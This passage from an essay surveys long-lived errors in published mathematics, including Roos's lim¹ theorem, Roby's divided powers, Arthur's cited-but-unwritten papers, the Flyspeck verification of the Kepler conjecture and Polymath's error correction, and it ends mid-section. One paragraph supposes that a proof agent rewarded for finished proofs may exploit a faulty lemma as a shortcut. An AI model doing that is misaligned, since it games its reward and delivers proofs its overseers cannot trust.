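Another of Voevodsky's errors did get into other people's work. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a paper that founded much of the theory of motivic cohomology, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, became public only in 1993 and took many more years to be accepted. Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93. Several groups studied that paper in seminars and used it. Voevodsky discovered that one of its key lemmas was false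 only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the paper while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A weaker, more complicated lemma was enough for every application, and Voevodsky published the correction in 2006.

The episode scared Voevodsky, who concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". Steingart found the same reliance on reputation among group theorists, but their papers ran to hundreds of pages. Voevodsky's readers had worked through his paper in seminars and still missed the mistake.

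### A missing hypothesis

Jan-Erik Roos published a false theorem in 1961 that many mathematicians knew and used for the next 41 years. It concerns sequences of abelian groups (groups in which a + b = b + a),

… → A₂ → A₁ → A₀,

where a map f takes each group to the next. Given an element bₙ of every Aₙ, one often needs elements aₙ with aₙ − f(aₙ₊₁) = bₙ for all n at once. A quantity called lim¹ measures the obstruction, and it is zero if a solution always exists. Suppose that every map is onto, so that each element of Aₙ comes from some element of Aₙ₊₁. Then one can start with any a₀, pick an a₁ with f(a₁) = a₀ − b₀, pick a₂ in the same way, and continue forever. The same conclusion holds under a weaker assumption, the Mittag-Leffler condition, which requires that the images of later groups in each Aₙ eventually stop shrinking.

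Mathematicians often work in abelian categories, more general settings that keep the basic algebra of abelian groups. Roos claimed that lim¹ is zero under the Mittag-Leffler condition in every abelian category where infinite products behave well. But the argument above picks elements one at a time, and the objects of an abstract category need not have elements.

Amnon Neeman found the error while working on triangulated categories, a related structure, which led him to some very strange abelian categories. He published the counterexample in 2002 as *A counterexample to a 1961 "theorem" in homological algebra*. The paper is short, and he kept it non-technical so that people who had used the theorem could follow it. Deligne contributed an appendix with another way to see the counterexample.

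Roos repaired his theorem in *Derived functors of inverse limits revisited* (2006) by adding the hypothesis that the category has a set of generators, a collection of objects large enough to tell any two different maps apart. Familiar categories with well-behaved products, such as the modules over a ring, have such a set. Results that applied the theorem to these categories needed only an extra line to say so, but results stated for all the categories in Roos's original theorem needed a new hypothesis or a new proof.

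### A symbol dropped in 1965

Norbert Roby's mistake lasted longer still, from 1965 to 2024, and came to light because two mathematicians tried to explain his work to a computer. Roby studied divided powers, which stand in for the expressions xⁿ/n! where division by n! is impossible. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, for instance, p! equals zero. A divided power structure is a family of maps γₙ that obey the rules xⁿ/n! would obey, such as

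γₘ(x) · γₙ(x) = (m+n choose m) · γₘ₊ₙ(x).

Crystalline cohomology, an important tool of modern number theory, is built on maps called divided powers. Buzzard's project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on it, so Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández began formalizing divided powers in Lean. In the summer of 2024, a step from the standard literature failed Lean's check.

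Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, describe what had gone wrong. Roby associated with each module M over a ring R an algebra Γ_R(M), and he had to show that divided powers exist on it. In 1963 he had correctly worked out what happens when one replaces R by another ring S:

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

In 1965 he misquoted his own formula, writing Γ_S(M) on the right and omitting the second "S ⊗". The existence proof relied on the misquoted version. A reader could have caught the mistake only by checking the earlier paper or by noticing that M is not a module over S, which makes the expression meaningless as written. Lean always detects this kind of mismatch.

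Buzzard (2024) wrote in *Fermat's Last Theorem — how it's going* that, by his own strict standard, all of crystalline cohomology vanished from the literature at that moment, along with the books and papers that depend on it. Neither he nor any expert he asked doubted that it would return, and several told him he was making a fuss about nothing. They thought a real problem would have surfaced long before, because mathematicians had used the theory so heavily since the 1970s.

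Roby, Grothendieck and Pierre Berthelot, who had developed crystalline cohomology, were all dead. Chambert-Loir began work on a repair. Meanwhile, in a London coffee shop, Buzzard told a colleague about the problem, and the colleague mentioned it at Stanford to the number theorist Brian Conrad. Conrad wrote to Buzzard, thought about the problem for several hours and remembered that a book by Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had a different proof in an appendix. When Buzzard later told Ogus that his appendix had solved the problem, Ogus replied that it contained several errors, but that he thought he knew how to fix them.

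The repair in Lean follows the main idea that Roby and the appendix share. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández replace R with a ring of polynomials with whole-number coefficients that maps onto it. Fractions of such polynomials include 1/n!, so over the fractions xⁿ/n! makes sense and gives divided powers at once. They then show that these restrict to the polynomial ring and carry over to R. The file runs to about 900 lines. At the end of 2025 it still took one proposition of Roby's, about bases of Γ_R(M), as an axiom, so in Lean the repaired theorem still rested on an unchecked lemma. (AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026, but Buzzard explained in *FLT*, a later post on his blog, that they followed an older proof.)

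### Papers cited before anyone wrote them

James Arthur's classification of automorphic representations, published as a book in 2013, had acknowledged gaps. Automorphic representations are the building blocks of certain highly symmetrical functions, and the conjectures of the Langlands programme tie them to questions about whole numbers. Arthur classified those that belong to symplectic and orthogonal groups, two large families of matrix groups, by relating them to the better understood case of all invertible matrices. For several steps, the book cited four papers that Arthur planned to write, listed as A24 to A27 in its bibliography. He had not published them when other mathematicians took over the work.

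Number theorists used the classification anyway, for results on the Gan–Gross–Prasad conjecture, the Beilinson–Bloch–Kato conjecture and many other problems. Chung Pang Mok extended it to unitary groups with the same arguments, so his version had the same gaps.

Atobe, Gan and four colleagues (2024), in *Local Intertwining Relations and Co-tempered A-packets of Classical Groups*, proved what three of the missing papers were supposed to contain. Colette Mœglin and Jean-Loup Waldspurger had already dealt with the remaining one, A24. Arthur had sketched methods for the hardest parts, but these led to very difficult calculations, so the six mathematicians developed a quite different approach. Completing the missing papers therefore took much more than writing up Arthur's sketches. The six also had to prove several technical results that Arthur and Mok had used without any reference and that were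 not on Arthur's list of gaps.

Arthur proves his main theorems together by induction, assuming them for smaller groups to prove them for the next size up. Some later results would have made the missing steps easier, but their proofs also assumed the classification for larger groups, so using them in the middle of the induction would have been circular. Hiraku Atobe and colleagues had to find new proofs, including one for a result of Atobe's own. Solomon met the same problem in the rewriting of the classification of finite simple groups.

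After 2024 the classification still depended on the twisted weighted fundamental lemma, a family of identities between integrals on different groups. Waldspurger had reduced this to two simpler statements. Pierre-Henri Chaudouard and Gérard Laumon had proved one of them for split groups, and experts expected their methods to work more widely, but nobody had written a proof of the rest. The November 2026 manuscript *The weighted fundamental lemma for non-split groups* proves both statements in equal characteristic, where power series replace p-adic numbers. Even mathematicians who care only about split groups needed this, because the inductive arguments pass through non-split groups. If the manuscript holds up, it closes the critical remaining gap, 13 years after the book.

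Because Arthur had said which statements lacked proofs, another team could start working on them. Nobody could have done this for the quasithin case in 1981. But a caveat in a book protects readers of later papers only if every paper in the chain of citations repeats it.

### How common errors are

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of published theorems that are wrong or lack a valid proof. People who formalize existing proofs are best placed to guess, because they have to read every line. On the mailing list of the proof assistant Isabelle, Lawrence Paulson and Manuel Eberl discussed a formalization that had led to a published correction. Paulson thought it might be the first time this had happened in the journal that printed the original, although people had found many errors with proof assistants. Eberl knew of another example. He added that it was at most a slight exaggeration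 to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases.

At the rate of major discrepancies that Axiom's agents found while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a 30-page paper would have roughly a 7% chance of containing one. This figure could be too high for ordinary mathematics, because the classification papers were unusually hard to check, or too low, because they had unusually motivated readers.

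AI systems now formalize papers fast enough to give a much better estimate of how often published lemmas are wrong or unproved, but only if someone records the errors found. Scientific American reports that Gauss, a system built by the company Math, Inc., turned a proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can detect and correct minor errors as they translate. This helps anyone who wants the formal proof, but the published paper stays uncorrected unless a person reports the mistake.

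*Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (The Machine Herald, 2026) reports that Joseph Tooby-Smith formalized a widely cited 2006 paper on the stability of a model with two Higgs fields and found that its central theorem was false.

### Why mathematics does not collapse

Mathematics has always contained many false lemmas, and most of it still works. This record looks alarming because a single false lemma is enough to prove anything.

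A plausible explanation is that mathematicians do not use the literature as a logical system. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) distinguishes between "official math", the derivation of theorems from axioms, and "secret math", the intuition people use to find those theorems. He says he knew one of his own theorems was true as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something of the kind ought to hold and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages of preliminaries, but other mathematicians have cited his preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book later filled in much of what was missing.

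On this view, an expert has a picture of the subject built from worked examples, analogies and half-remembered failures, and a proof is partly a check on that picture. The picture influences which statements the expert tries to prove, so most of them are true even when the first proof is bad. It also limits the damage from other people's mistakes, because an expert tends to use a lemma in the kind of case it was meant for and to suspect the lemma when it leads to an absurd conclusion.

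The reliability of an argument that uses many published statements could depend heavily on how often the wrongly proved ones are still true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of published proofs are wrong, but experts choose statements so well that 95% of the wrongly proved ones are true anyway. Then 99.5% of all the statements are true, and an argument that needs 100 of them, chosen independently, has a 61% chance of using only true ones. If only half of the wrongly proved statements were true, 95% of all the statements would still be true, but the argument's chance would drop to 0.6%.

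Most of the cases fit. Roby's theorem was true, and so were the statements Arthur left unproved, as far as anyone has since checked them. Roos's theorem needed one more hypothesis, which the usual examples satisfy. Voevodsky's false lemma could be replaced by a true one that served the same purpose. The experts who told Buzzard not to worry also had better evidence than familiarity. Number theorists use crystalline methods to compare different cohomology theories, and a false foundation would probably have produced a conflict somewhere. But that evidence doesn't show whether the printed proof is valid. People who apply a true theorem get correct answers even if its proof is invalid, which helps explain how Roby's slip survived for 59 years.

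Intuition misled Kapranov and Voevodsky in their paper. Conway and Wales had been right to trust their conviction about the Rudvalis group over an argument against it, but Voevodsky was wrong when he dismissed Simpson's counterexample with much the same conviction. Grothendieck's idea was attractive, and the strict version fitted it well. Intuition helps people reject false statements that clash with their expectations, but it is much less useful against false statements that agree with them. Other mathematicians limited the damage because they had their own doubts and avoided the theorem.

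Shared intuition can also leave an easy fact undiscovered. In an ordinary finite group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity. Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for finite group schemes, a geometric generalisation, and some 60 years later, in July 2026, an AI model found a counterexample of order 4. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the problem without success, describes the counterexample in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), on his Xena Project blog. The formal proof is 1,076 lines long.

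Relying on intuition also lets unproved results pile up. Bessis once announced a theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. He later realised that claiming the result had removed anyone's incentive to do so.

### Agents that have only the text

A worker in an agent hierarchy often receives a lemma as a bare statement, or as a statement with a proof attached. It is an open question how much of an expert's protection against errors the worker has. Crystalline cohomology was saved partly because Conrad knew the literature. Language models have absorbed a great deal of mathematics and are good at finding known results. Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, writes that people used ChatGPT to discover that many of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open had already been solved. Text alone can also be enough to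 rebuild a proof, since Math, Inc. gave Gauss only the published paper for the sphere-packing proof.

Models also introduce errors when they restate what they have read. Buzzard wanted an exposition of finite group schemes for his Fermat project, so he gave two AI models some classic papers and had them write one together. The exposition described a standard construction incorrectly, and Buzzard, an expert, missed the mistake when he read it. A formalization tool then found an explicit counterexample. If other agents had been using the exposition as their source, they would have inherited a false lemma that was not in the original papers.

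Reading a statement literally can also help catch errors. In 1994 Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian refuted a conjecture of Erdős with a counterexample in which one parameter was 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial counterexample with numbers like 2. The published conjecture lacked a hypothesis, which human readers had apparently supplied without being told. An agent that reads literally is well suited to finding such a fault if its task is to test the statement. If its task is to prove something else and it may assume the faulty statement, it can use the fault as a shortcut. An expert would distrust a proof that came so easily, but an agent rewarded for finished proofs may have no reason to.

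Agents that formalize everything down to the axioms still need this distrust for statements, but not for proofs. Agents that cite a result without formalizing it depend on what people have written about it, and mathematicians leave a lot out. Ogus knew that his appendix contained errors and had some idea of how to fix them, but Buzzard, whose project had just relied on it, learned of them only over lunch.

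## The Kepler conjecture: referees, then a machine-checked proof

The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof knew that nobody had fully checked it and told the journal so, whereas readers of Roby and Roos assumed that somebody had checked the theorems they were using. Twelve referees worked on the proof for about four years before giving up. Thomas Hales, its main author, then led a project of more than 11 years to have computers check it instead.

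### The conjecture and the 1998 proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%, when extended in every direction. Infinitely many other arrangements are equally dense, because each new layer of balls can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below.

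Jeffrey Lagarias's introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* explains why the problem is hard. A packing has infinitely many balls, so a proof needs a way to work on a few at a time. The obvious way is to give each ball a cell, made up of the points closer to its centre than to any other, and limit how much of the cell the ball can fill. A limit of 74% for every cell would prove the conjecture, but 12 neighbours can surround a ball so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, and the ball then fills about 75.5% of it. Such cells can't fill space by themselves, so a proof has to count some of the empty space in the surrounding cells as part of the crowded one, and the rules for doing this get complicated.

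Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson found rules that worked and announced their proof in August 1998. They supposed that a denser packing existed. Some ball in it would have to be surrounded too tightly, and they represented the pattern of its neighbours as a graph, a diagram of points joined by lines. The written part of the proof derives properties that every such graph must have, and graphs with these properties are called tame. A Java program listed every tame graph, just over 5,000 in total. Hales and Ferguson had to rule out each one as a potential counterexample, except those that belong to the best known packings.

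They did this by showing that the distances and angles in each case would have to satisfy contradictory conditions. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example of the method. Suppose a counterexample needed a number x with x ≥ 2 and x + x² ≤ 3. Writing y for x² gives the linear conditions x ≥ 2, y ≥ 4 and x + y ≤ 3. Adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the third. The real proof required about 100,000 linear problems, most of them far larger.

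The proof also relied on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with six variables because a tetrahedron has six edges. The programs proved these with interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed bounds on a function over a whole range of inputs. For x − arctan x with x from 1 to 2, the simplest version gives bounds of −0.11 and 1.22, which are too loose to prove that the function is positive. A version that also uses derivatives gives 0.108 and 0.927, which proves it. When the bounds are still too loose, the program cuts the range into smaller pieces and computes bounds on each.

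The written proof came to about 300 pages. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, count more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and another 137,000 by Ferguson, much of it copied from one place to another. Hales and Ferguson wrote separate programs for the inequalities so that they could catch each other's bugs. Comparing the programs would expose a bug in one of them, but not a mistake in the list of inequalities that both were written to prove.

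### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious mathematics journals, asked Hales to submit the proof. According to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004), its editors hoped that a complete check would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs. They appointed 12 referees, while most journals use one to three, and held a conference in 1999 to start the work. Gábor Fejes Tóth led the panel, and most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

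The referees worked through the logic of the argument, checked particular claims in detail and ran some computer experiments. Every claim they tested was essentially correct, but they couldn't inspect all three gigabytes of code and output. According to the 2009 revision by Hales and colleagues, the referees only glanced at the Java program that listed the tame graphs, even though a single missing graph could have hidden a counterexample.

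Fejes Tóth finally reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that the panel could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it in the future either, "because they have run out of energy". Hales writes in his 2024 retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

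Spot checks are better at showing that errors are rare than at showing that there are none. Suppose the referees had checked 300 randomly chosen claims (an invented number) and found no mistakes. They could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the claims were wrong, but a proof with a thousand inequalities could still contain several false ones. Their 99% certainty must therefore have rested partly on their understanding of the method and perhaps on their belief in the conjecture, which most mathematicians shared.

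The manuscript made the referees' work harder because it consisted of separate papers, written somewhat like lab reports, whose notation didn't always match. The editors had asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. MacPherson wondered in his letter whether a clearer manuscript would have let the referees reach a definite answer. The dependency graph was also missing links. The published proof cites one computation as CALC-821707685, but Hales and colleagues write that a reader won't find that label on the website that holds the code.

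The *Annals* published an abridged proof in 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The *Annals* had planned to attach a note saying that parts of the proof had been impossible to check. *Full proof?* (Davies 2006) reports that there was sharp disagreement over whether to declare such reservations, and that the editors then settled for a general statement about computer-assisted proofs. That statement, on the journal's *Editorial Board* page, says that referees will check the human part in the traditional way, while the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line". It mentions neither the Kepler conjecture nor the 99%. The foreword in *Discrete & Computational Geometry* described more openly how hard the proof was to check, so the two versions gave readers different accounts of the refereeing.

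Checking the proof was the bottleneck, and the referees admitted that they could not finish it. Their candour was probably useful, because saying they were 99% certain left a well-defined job that was worth somebody's time. Gorenstein's announcement that the classification of finite simple groups was complete did not leave such a job.

### Flyspeck

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, while his paper was still awaiting a decision. It aimed to formalize both the text of the proof and its computations. The name contains the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". Hales admits that he began the project out of frustration, as a way to bypass the referees.

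Hales first had to do the rewriting he had earlier avoided. At one point the revised text reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a simpler way to divide up space. It needed more cases and longer computations but much less text, so Hales rebuilt the proof around it. His book *Dense Sphere Packings* (2012) was the blueprint for the formal proof. It spelled out every hypothesis, broke long proofs into short lemmas and kept the chapters as independent as possible, so that many people could work at once. Lemmas had random seven-letter codes, such as OUIJTWY, in both the book and the formal files, so the team could match them even after renumbering.

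Hales's group in Pittsburgh and a group in Hanoi formalized much of the text in the proof assistant HOL Light, using John Harrison's libraries of geometry and analysis. A group in Munich under Tobias Nipkow verified the list of tame graphs in a different proof assistant, Isabelle. Alexey Solovyev did most of the work on the other computations.

Hales was the orchestrator of Flyspeck, and checking contributions was much easier for him than for Gorenstein, who had to rely on other people's judgement of whether Mason's 800 pages amounted to a proof. Any formal proof of a lemma advanced Flyspeck, as Hales puts it, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". He could run a contributor's file to see whether it proved the lemma in the plan, without trusting the contributor or understanding the argument.

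The team made the large computations manageable by separating the search for an answer from checking it. In the small example above, the hard part is finding which conditions to add. An ordinary program can do this without being trusted, because HOL Light only has to repeat the addition and confirm the contradiction. HOL Light checked 43,078 linear problems this way in about 15 hours. The nonlinear inequalities took far longer, because HOL Light has to prove the result of every arithmetic operation as a theorem. Solovyev's program split them into more than 23,000 pieces, and verifying these took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud in the summer of 2014. Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the calculation that October and got identical results.

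The project finished in August 2014. It had produced about half a million lines of code and taken an estimated 20 work years, just as Hales had forecast at the start. Finding the original proof had taken him and Ferguson perhaps eight work years, counting from January 1994, when Hales turned to it full-time. On this rough count, the formal check cost two and a half times as much as the discovery. (In 2026 Axiom's agents wrote about 86 times as many lines in 24 days, although lines of Lean and HOL Light are not strictly comparable.)

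Hales also had less trouble recruiting people than the group theorists rewriting the classification did. Five doctoral theses came directly out of Flyspeck, probably because its participants were developing new methods of verification as well as tidying up an old proof.

### The errors

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The list in the 2009 revision, which appeared in a journal in 2010, includes misprints, a misplaced decimal point (0.2274 for 0.02274) and constants whose definition had been left out of the published version. Some errors took more work to fix. The bound in one lemma did not follow from the theorem cited for it, and Hales and colleagues needed a new argument and several more computer calculations.

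The most serious error was in the main estimate, the hardest part of the text. The proof divides the directions around a central ball into regions with neighbouring balls at their corners, and the main estimate deals with regions bounded by a single polygon. But a region can have a hole, for example where three neighbours form a separate triangle inside. The original proof slid the triangle, without changing the relevant quantities, until it was close enough to the rest of the boundary to be joined to it. It did not account for the possibility that another ball might block the triangle on the way.

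The revision takes 13 pages to show that this can't happen. In one case, two edges with no endpoint in common lie between the moving ball and the obstacle. If balls of radius 1 touched, the two edges would have to pass within 1.044 of each other. Another lemma shows that edges of the permitted lengths stay farther apart than that, so the balls never touch.

This gap was in the theoretical part of the proof, which Thomas had described as successfully checked. The editors' doubts had been about the code, where the Munich group found that the original list of tame graphs was complete. The list had 5,128 entries, though 2,771 would have been enough. The extra entries were duplicates or graphs that weren't tame, and they did no harm because the later programs ruled them out too.

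The Java program contained a bug in a part that the original proof never ran. When the rewritten proof needed a new list, the bug caused an early draft to miss two graphs. A referee who had tested only the program's original output would have found nothing wrong. Agents face a similar risk when they reuse code that an earlier project has tested, since the new task may run parts of the code that the earlier project never ran.

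None of these errors was fatal. Hales and his colleagues noticed the gap in the main estimate while preparing the blueprint, so writing the argument out in full was enough to expose it. The theorem is now secure because Flyspeck verified the rewritten proof. Nobody has formally checked the 1998 proof, and Hales and his colleagues say in their official account that they can't vouch for its original text or code.

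### What a reader still has to trust

A reader can rely on Flyspeck without reading most of its half million lines, but has to trust the HOL Light kernel that checked them. The kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and experts have examined it closely. Mark Adams also replayed the main part of the proof in a separate program, HOL Zero. An undetected kernel error is therefore unlikely.

The final statement needs a human reader. It says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r around the origin contains at most

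πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. Here V is the set of centres of balls of radius 1, so any two of its points are at least 2 apart. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the balls fill at most about π/√18 + c/r of it, and c/r shrinks to nothing as r grows.

Because c comes before r in this statement, a single c has to work for spheres of every size. If the order were reversed, one could choose a large enough c for each sphere, and the statement would be trivially true. A proof assistant would accept a proof of either version. The team left volumes out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to check. They also proved basic facts about the remaining symbols, such as that their π equals the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …).

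The pieces also have to fit together. In 2014 no single run of a proof assistant had produced the whole theorem. HOL Light had proved that the conjecture follows if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. To combine the inequalities from many separate runs, the team built a special version of HOL Light that accepted a theorem from another run only if the theorem's digital fingerprint and the full history of its definitions and axioms matched. This handoff is far stricter than a prose summary. Under a rule like this, the 94% in the monitor example could not have moved up a level without an exact definition of what it measured.

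The handoff from Isabelle was weaker. Hales translated the statement about tame graphs into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes it. If he had mistranslated a definition, the Isabelle and HOL Light theorems could both be correct without proving the conjecture. The two systems also defined planar graphs differently. In Isabelle, a graph was planar if an algorithm Hales had designed around 1993 could draw it, while the HOL Light library used a formula relating the numbers of points, lines and regions. The team had to prove that the two definitions were compatible, which Hales remembers as "a very unpleasant experience".

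Hales still calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The statement concerns only finite lists, so its truth can't depend on differences between the two logics, which is some reassurance. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and Harrison produced another, partly automated translation, but Hales notes that someone still has to check whether it agrees with his.

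## Open collaborations: Polymath, the Liquid Tensor Experiment and the Equational Theories Project

Hales could accept a formal proof of a Flyspeck lemma from anybody, but most of his contributors belonged to a few research groups. Three other projects were much more open. In the Polymath projects, which began in 2009, mathematicians worked in public blog comments and checked one another's arguments by reading them. Volunteers in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, from 2020 to 2022, formalized a proof that its author didn't fully trust. More than 50 contributors to the Equational Theories Project settled about 22 million small questions between September 2024 and April 2025, and Lean checked the answers.

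### Polymath's comment threads

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large crowd could do mathematics together, and proposed testing this by looking for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if a player marks any fixed share of the cells on a noughts-and-crosses board, even 1%, the marked cells must contain a complete line once the board has enough dimensions. The only known proof, from 1991, was difficult and borrowed tools from another field. Six weeks later Gowers announced that the participants had found an elementary proof, although writing it up took closer to six months.

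Polymath's rules encouraged people to post early. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, quote one of them: "It's OK for a mathematical thought to be tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect." Another was that each comment should make a "quantum of progress". According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), the rules also discouraged people from working alone for long without reporting to the blog. People who followed these rules exposed their mistakes to others before building much on them.

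Gowers and Terence Tao hosted many of the discussions. They also summarised progress, judged which ideas were worth pursuing and made important contributions to the proofs. When a thread grew too long, the host opened a new one that began with a summary. Summaries lose detail, but the original comments, about 800 by the end of the first project, stayed online, so anyone who doubted a summary could check it against them.

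The first Polymath project had fewer than 50 active participants, according to Pease, Martin and colleagues (2020) in *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice*. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. In a study of the comment log described by Pease and colleagues, Cranshaw and Kittur found that the core group joined very early, and suspected that the technical material soon made it hard for newcomers to catch up. Seniority didn't predict how much people contributed or how important their contributions were, and some participants made only a few comments but very important ones.

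In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared Polymath's research projects with its "mini-polymaths", in which people worked together online on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fewer people accounted for most of the activity on the research problems. This left a handful of expert readers to catch mistakes in hard arguments, though a larger audience followed along and caught some of the simpler mistakes.

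Open discussion exposes many errors. Martin and Pease sampled conversations on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and found that participants acknowledged and corrected an error in 37% of them. In one mini-polymath, 27 people took 74 minutes to solve a problem that describes a line rotating about a point like a windmill. Several participants misread the problem and pictured a line that extended in only one direction from the point, as a windmill's sail does. An equilateral triangle with an extra point at its centre then looked like a counterexample, and the disagreement over it revealed the misreading.

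*CrowdMath* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough error rate for the Polymath-style programme of the same name, which is for school and university students. The paper traced the discussions behind 164 results that the students completed between 2016 and 2025. In 16 of them, about one in ten, somebody had claimed a proof that contained a significant error. The true rate of false claims was probably higher, because the dataset leaves out attempts that never led to a result.

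Muckatira and colleagues also tested whether six AI models could recognise which posts completed a proof. When the models failed to recognise such a post, they called it erroneous 28% of the time, usually citing a specific supposed mistake. More than half of the posts they called erroneous came from discussions whose results later appeared in peer-reviewed papers. Newer models would probably do better, but an automated reviewer that raises many false alarms would take up the time of the few people able to check them.

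None of these studies measured how long it took to catch a mistake. The best evidence of that is the dated log of one project.

### A bound on prime gaps, corrected in two days

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. This was the first such bound proved without relying on a conjecture, and Zhang had made little effort to minimize it. Polymath8 formed within weeks to lower it.

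The method uses patterns of whole numbers called admissible tuples. A pattern is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one possible remainder on division by p. The pattern (0, 2, 6) is admissible, but (0, 2, 4) is not, because its members leave all three remainders on division by 3, so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

Zhang proved that every admissible pattern of k numbers, with k = 3,500,000, can be shifted along the number line to infinitely many positions where it contains at least two primes. Those primes can't be farther apart than the pattern is wide, so the bound falls if somebody proves the result for a smaller k or finds a narrower admissible pattern of k numbers.

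In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' accounts, Tao recalls that the work settled into a production line of five groups. Two groups improved different estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined these estimates. A fourth used the result to obtain a value of k, and a fifth searched for narrow patterns of size k. Both advances and mistakes usually reached the last group within a day or so.

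Polymath8's public log, *Bounded gaps between primes*, records one such mistake. On 10 June Gergely Harcos and a participant with the username v08ltu lowered k from 26,024 to 23,283 by controlling an error term more efficiently. By 11 June the log listed a pattern 252,804 wide, down from the previous best of 285,210 and apparently built for the new k. The same entry reported a problem with the calculation of k. On 12 June Tao and v08ltu posted a version that avoided the problem and gave k = 22,951. Harcos lowered this to 22,949, and Wouter Castryck found a pattern 249,180 wide.

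The error turned out to be repairable. Any admissible pattern of 23,283 numbers contains an admissible pattern of 22,949, so the corrected result implies the faulty one. The bound of 252,804 was therefore already true on 11 June, although nobody could have known it then.

Other mistakes came from outside the project. On 7 June the participants posted several improvements that they had to retract because of problems in a new preprint by János Pintz. Polymath8 listed corrections to the preprint. One was to a wrong exponent, which affected the numbers in the rest of the preprint. Another was to a step that Pintz had called an "easy calculation", which relied on an unjustified estimate carried over from an earlier paper by Pintz and Yoichi Motohashi. The participants had confirmed new values by 8 June.

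Corrections came quickly partly because other people needed each number immediately and had reason to check its source. The log also showed which figures were in doubt. One question mark meant that a value was unconfirmed, two meant that it was only the theoretical limit of a method, and a line through it meant that its author had retracted the calculation. The group searching for patterns could therefore start work on an unconfirmed k without mistaking it for an established one. In the earlier monitor example, a similar mark on the 94% would have shown the manager that nobody had checked the labels.

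This phase ended with a bound of 4,680, which a later phase with James Maynard lowered to 246. The write-up of the first phase ran to 163 pages. Its length surprised Tao, who noted that nobody had needed to absorb the whole argument during the research. By 21 October participants had proofread the main sections at least twice. Emmanuel Kowalski, a contributor, also checked the text line by line, recalculated every numerical constant, and found one rather minor mathematical mistake. The referees then found a few more. So errors that affected the next group's work came to light in a day or two, while some that affected nobody's work remained after months of proofreading.

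Harcos publicly posted several proofs of an inequality that turned out to be false, and they are still on the blog. He didn't regret posting them, but other participants in the Polymath collection warned junior mathematicians that working in public could be embarrassing and that credit was uncertain. In the classification of finite simple groups, people who found an error usually wrote privately to the author. Polymath's participants had agreed in advance that being wrong in public was normal, which made it easier to report a mistake where everyone who relied on the result could see it.

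### How a blueprint works

A Polymath thread records ideas in the order people had them, whereas a blueprint sets out a whole proof before anyone starts formalizing it. The blueprint is a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language, linked to the Lean code that will replace it. Hales's book served the same purpose for Flyspeck. Patrick Massot wrote the blueprint software that most Lean projects use, and teams of AI agents now use blueprints too.

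*On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) describes the blueprint for one such project. The blueprint contained expanded versions of every statement and proof in the paper, including the "obvious" steps that mathematicians normally leave out. Writing it required no knowledge of Lean. For each result, a blueprint's author lists the other results used in its proof and the name of its Lean version. The software uses these lists to draw a dependency graph, coloured to show which parts are finished, and a volunteer can pick any result that is ready to formalize.

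Here is an invented blueprint with five results, in which n is any whole number greater than 1.

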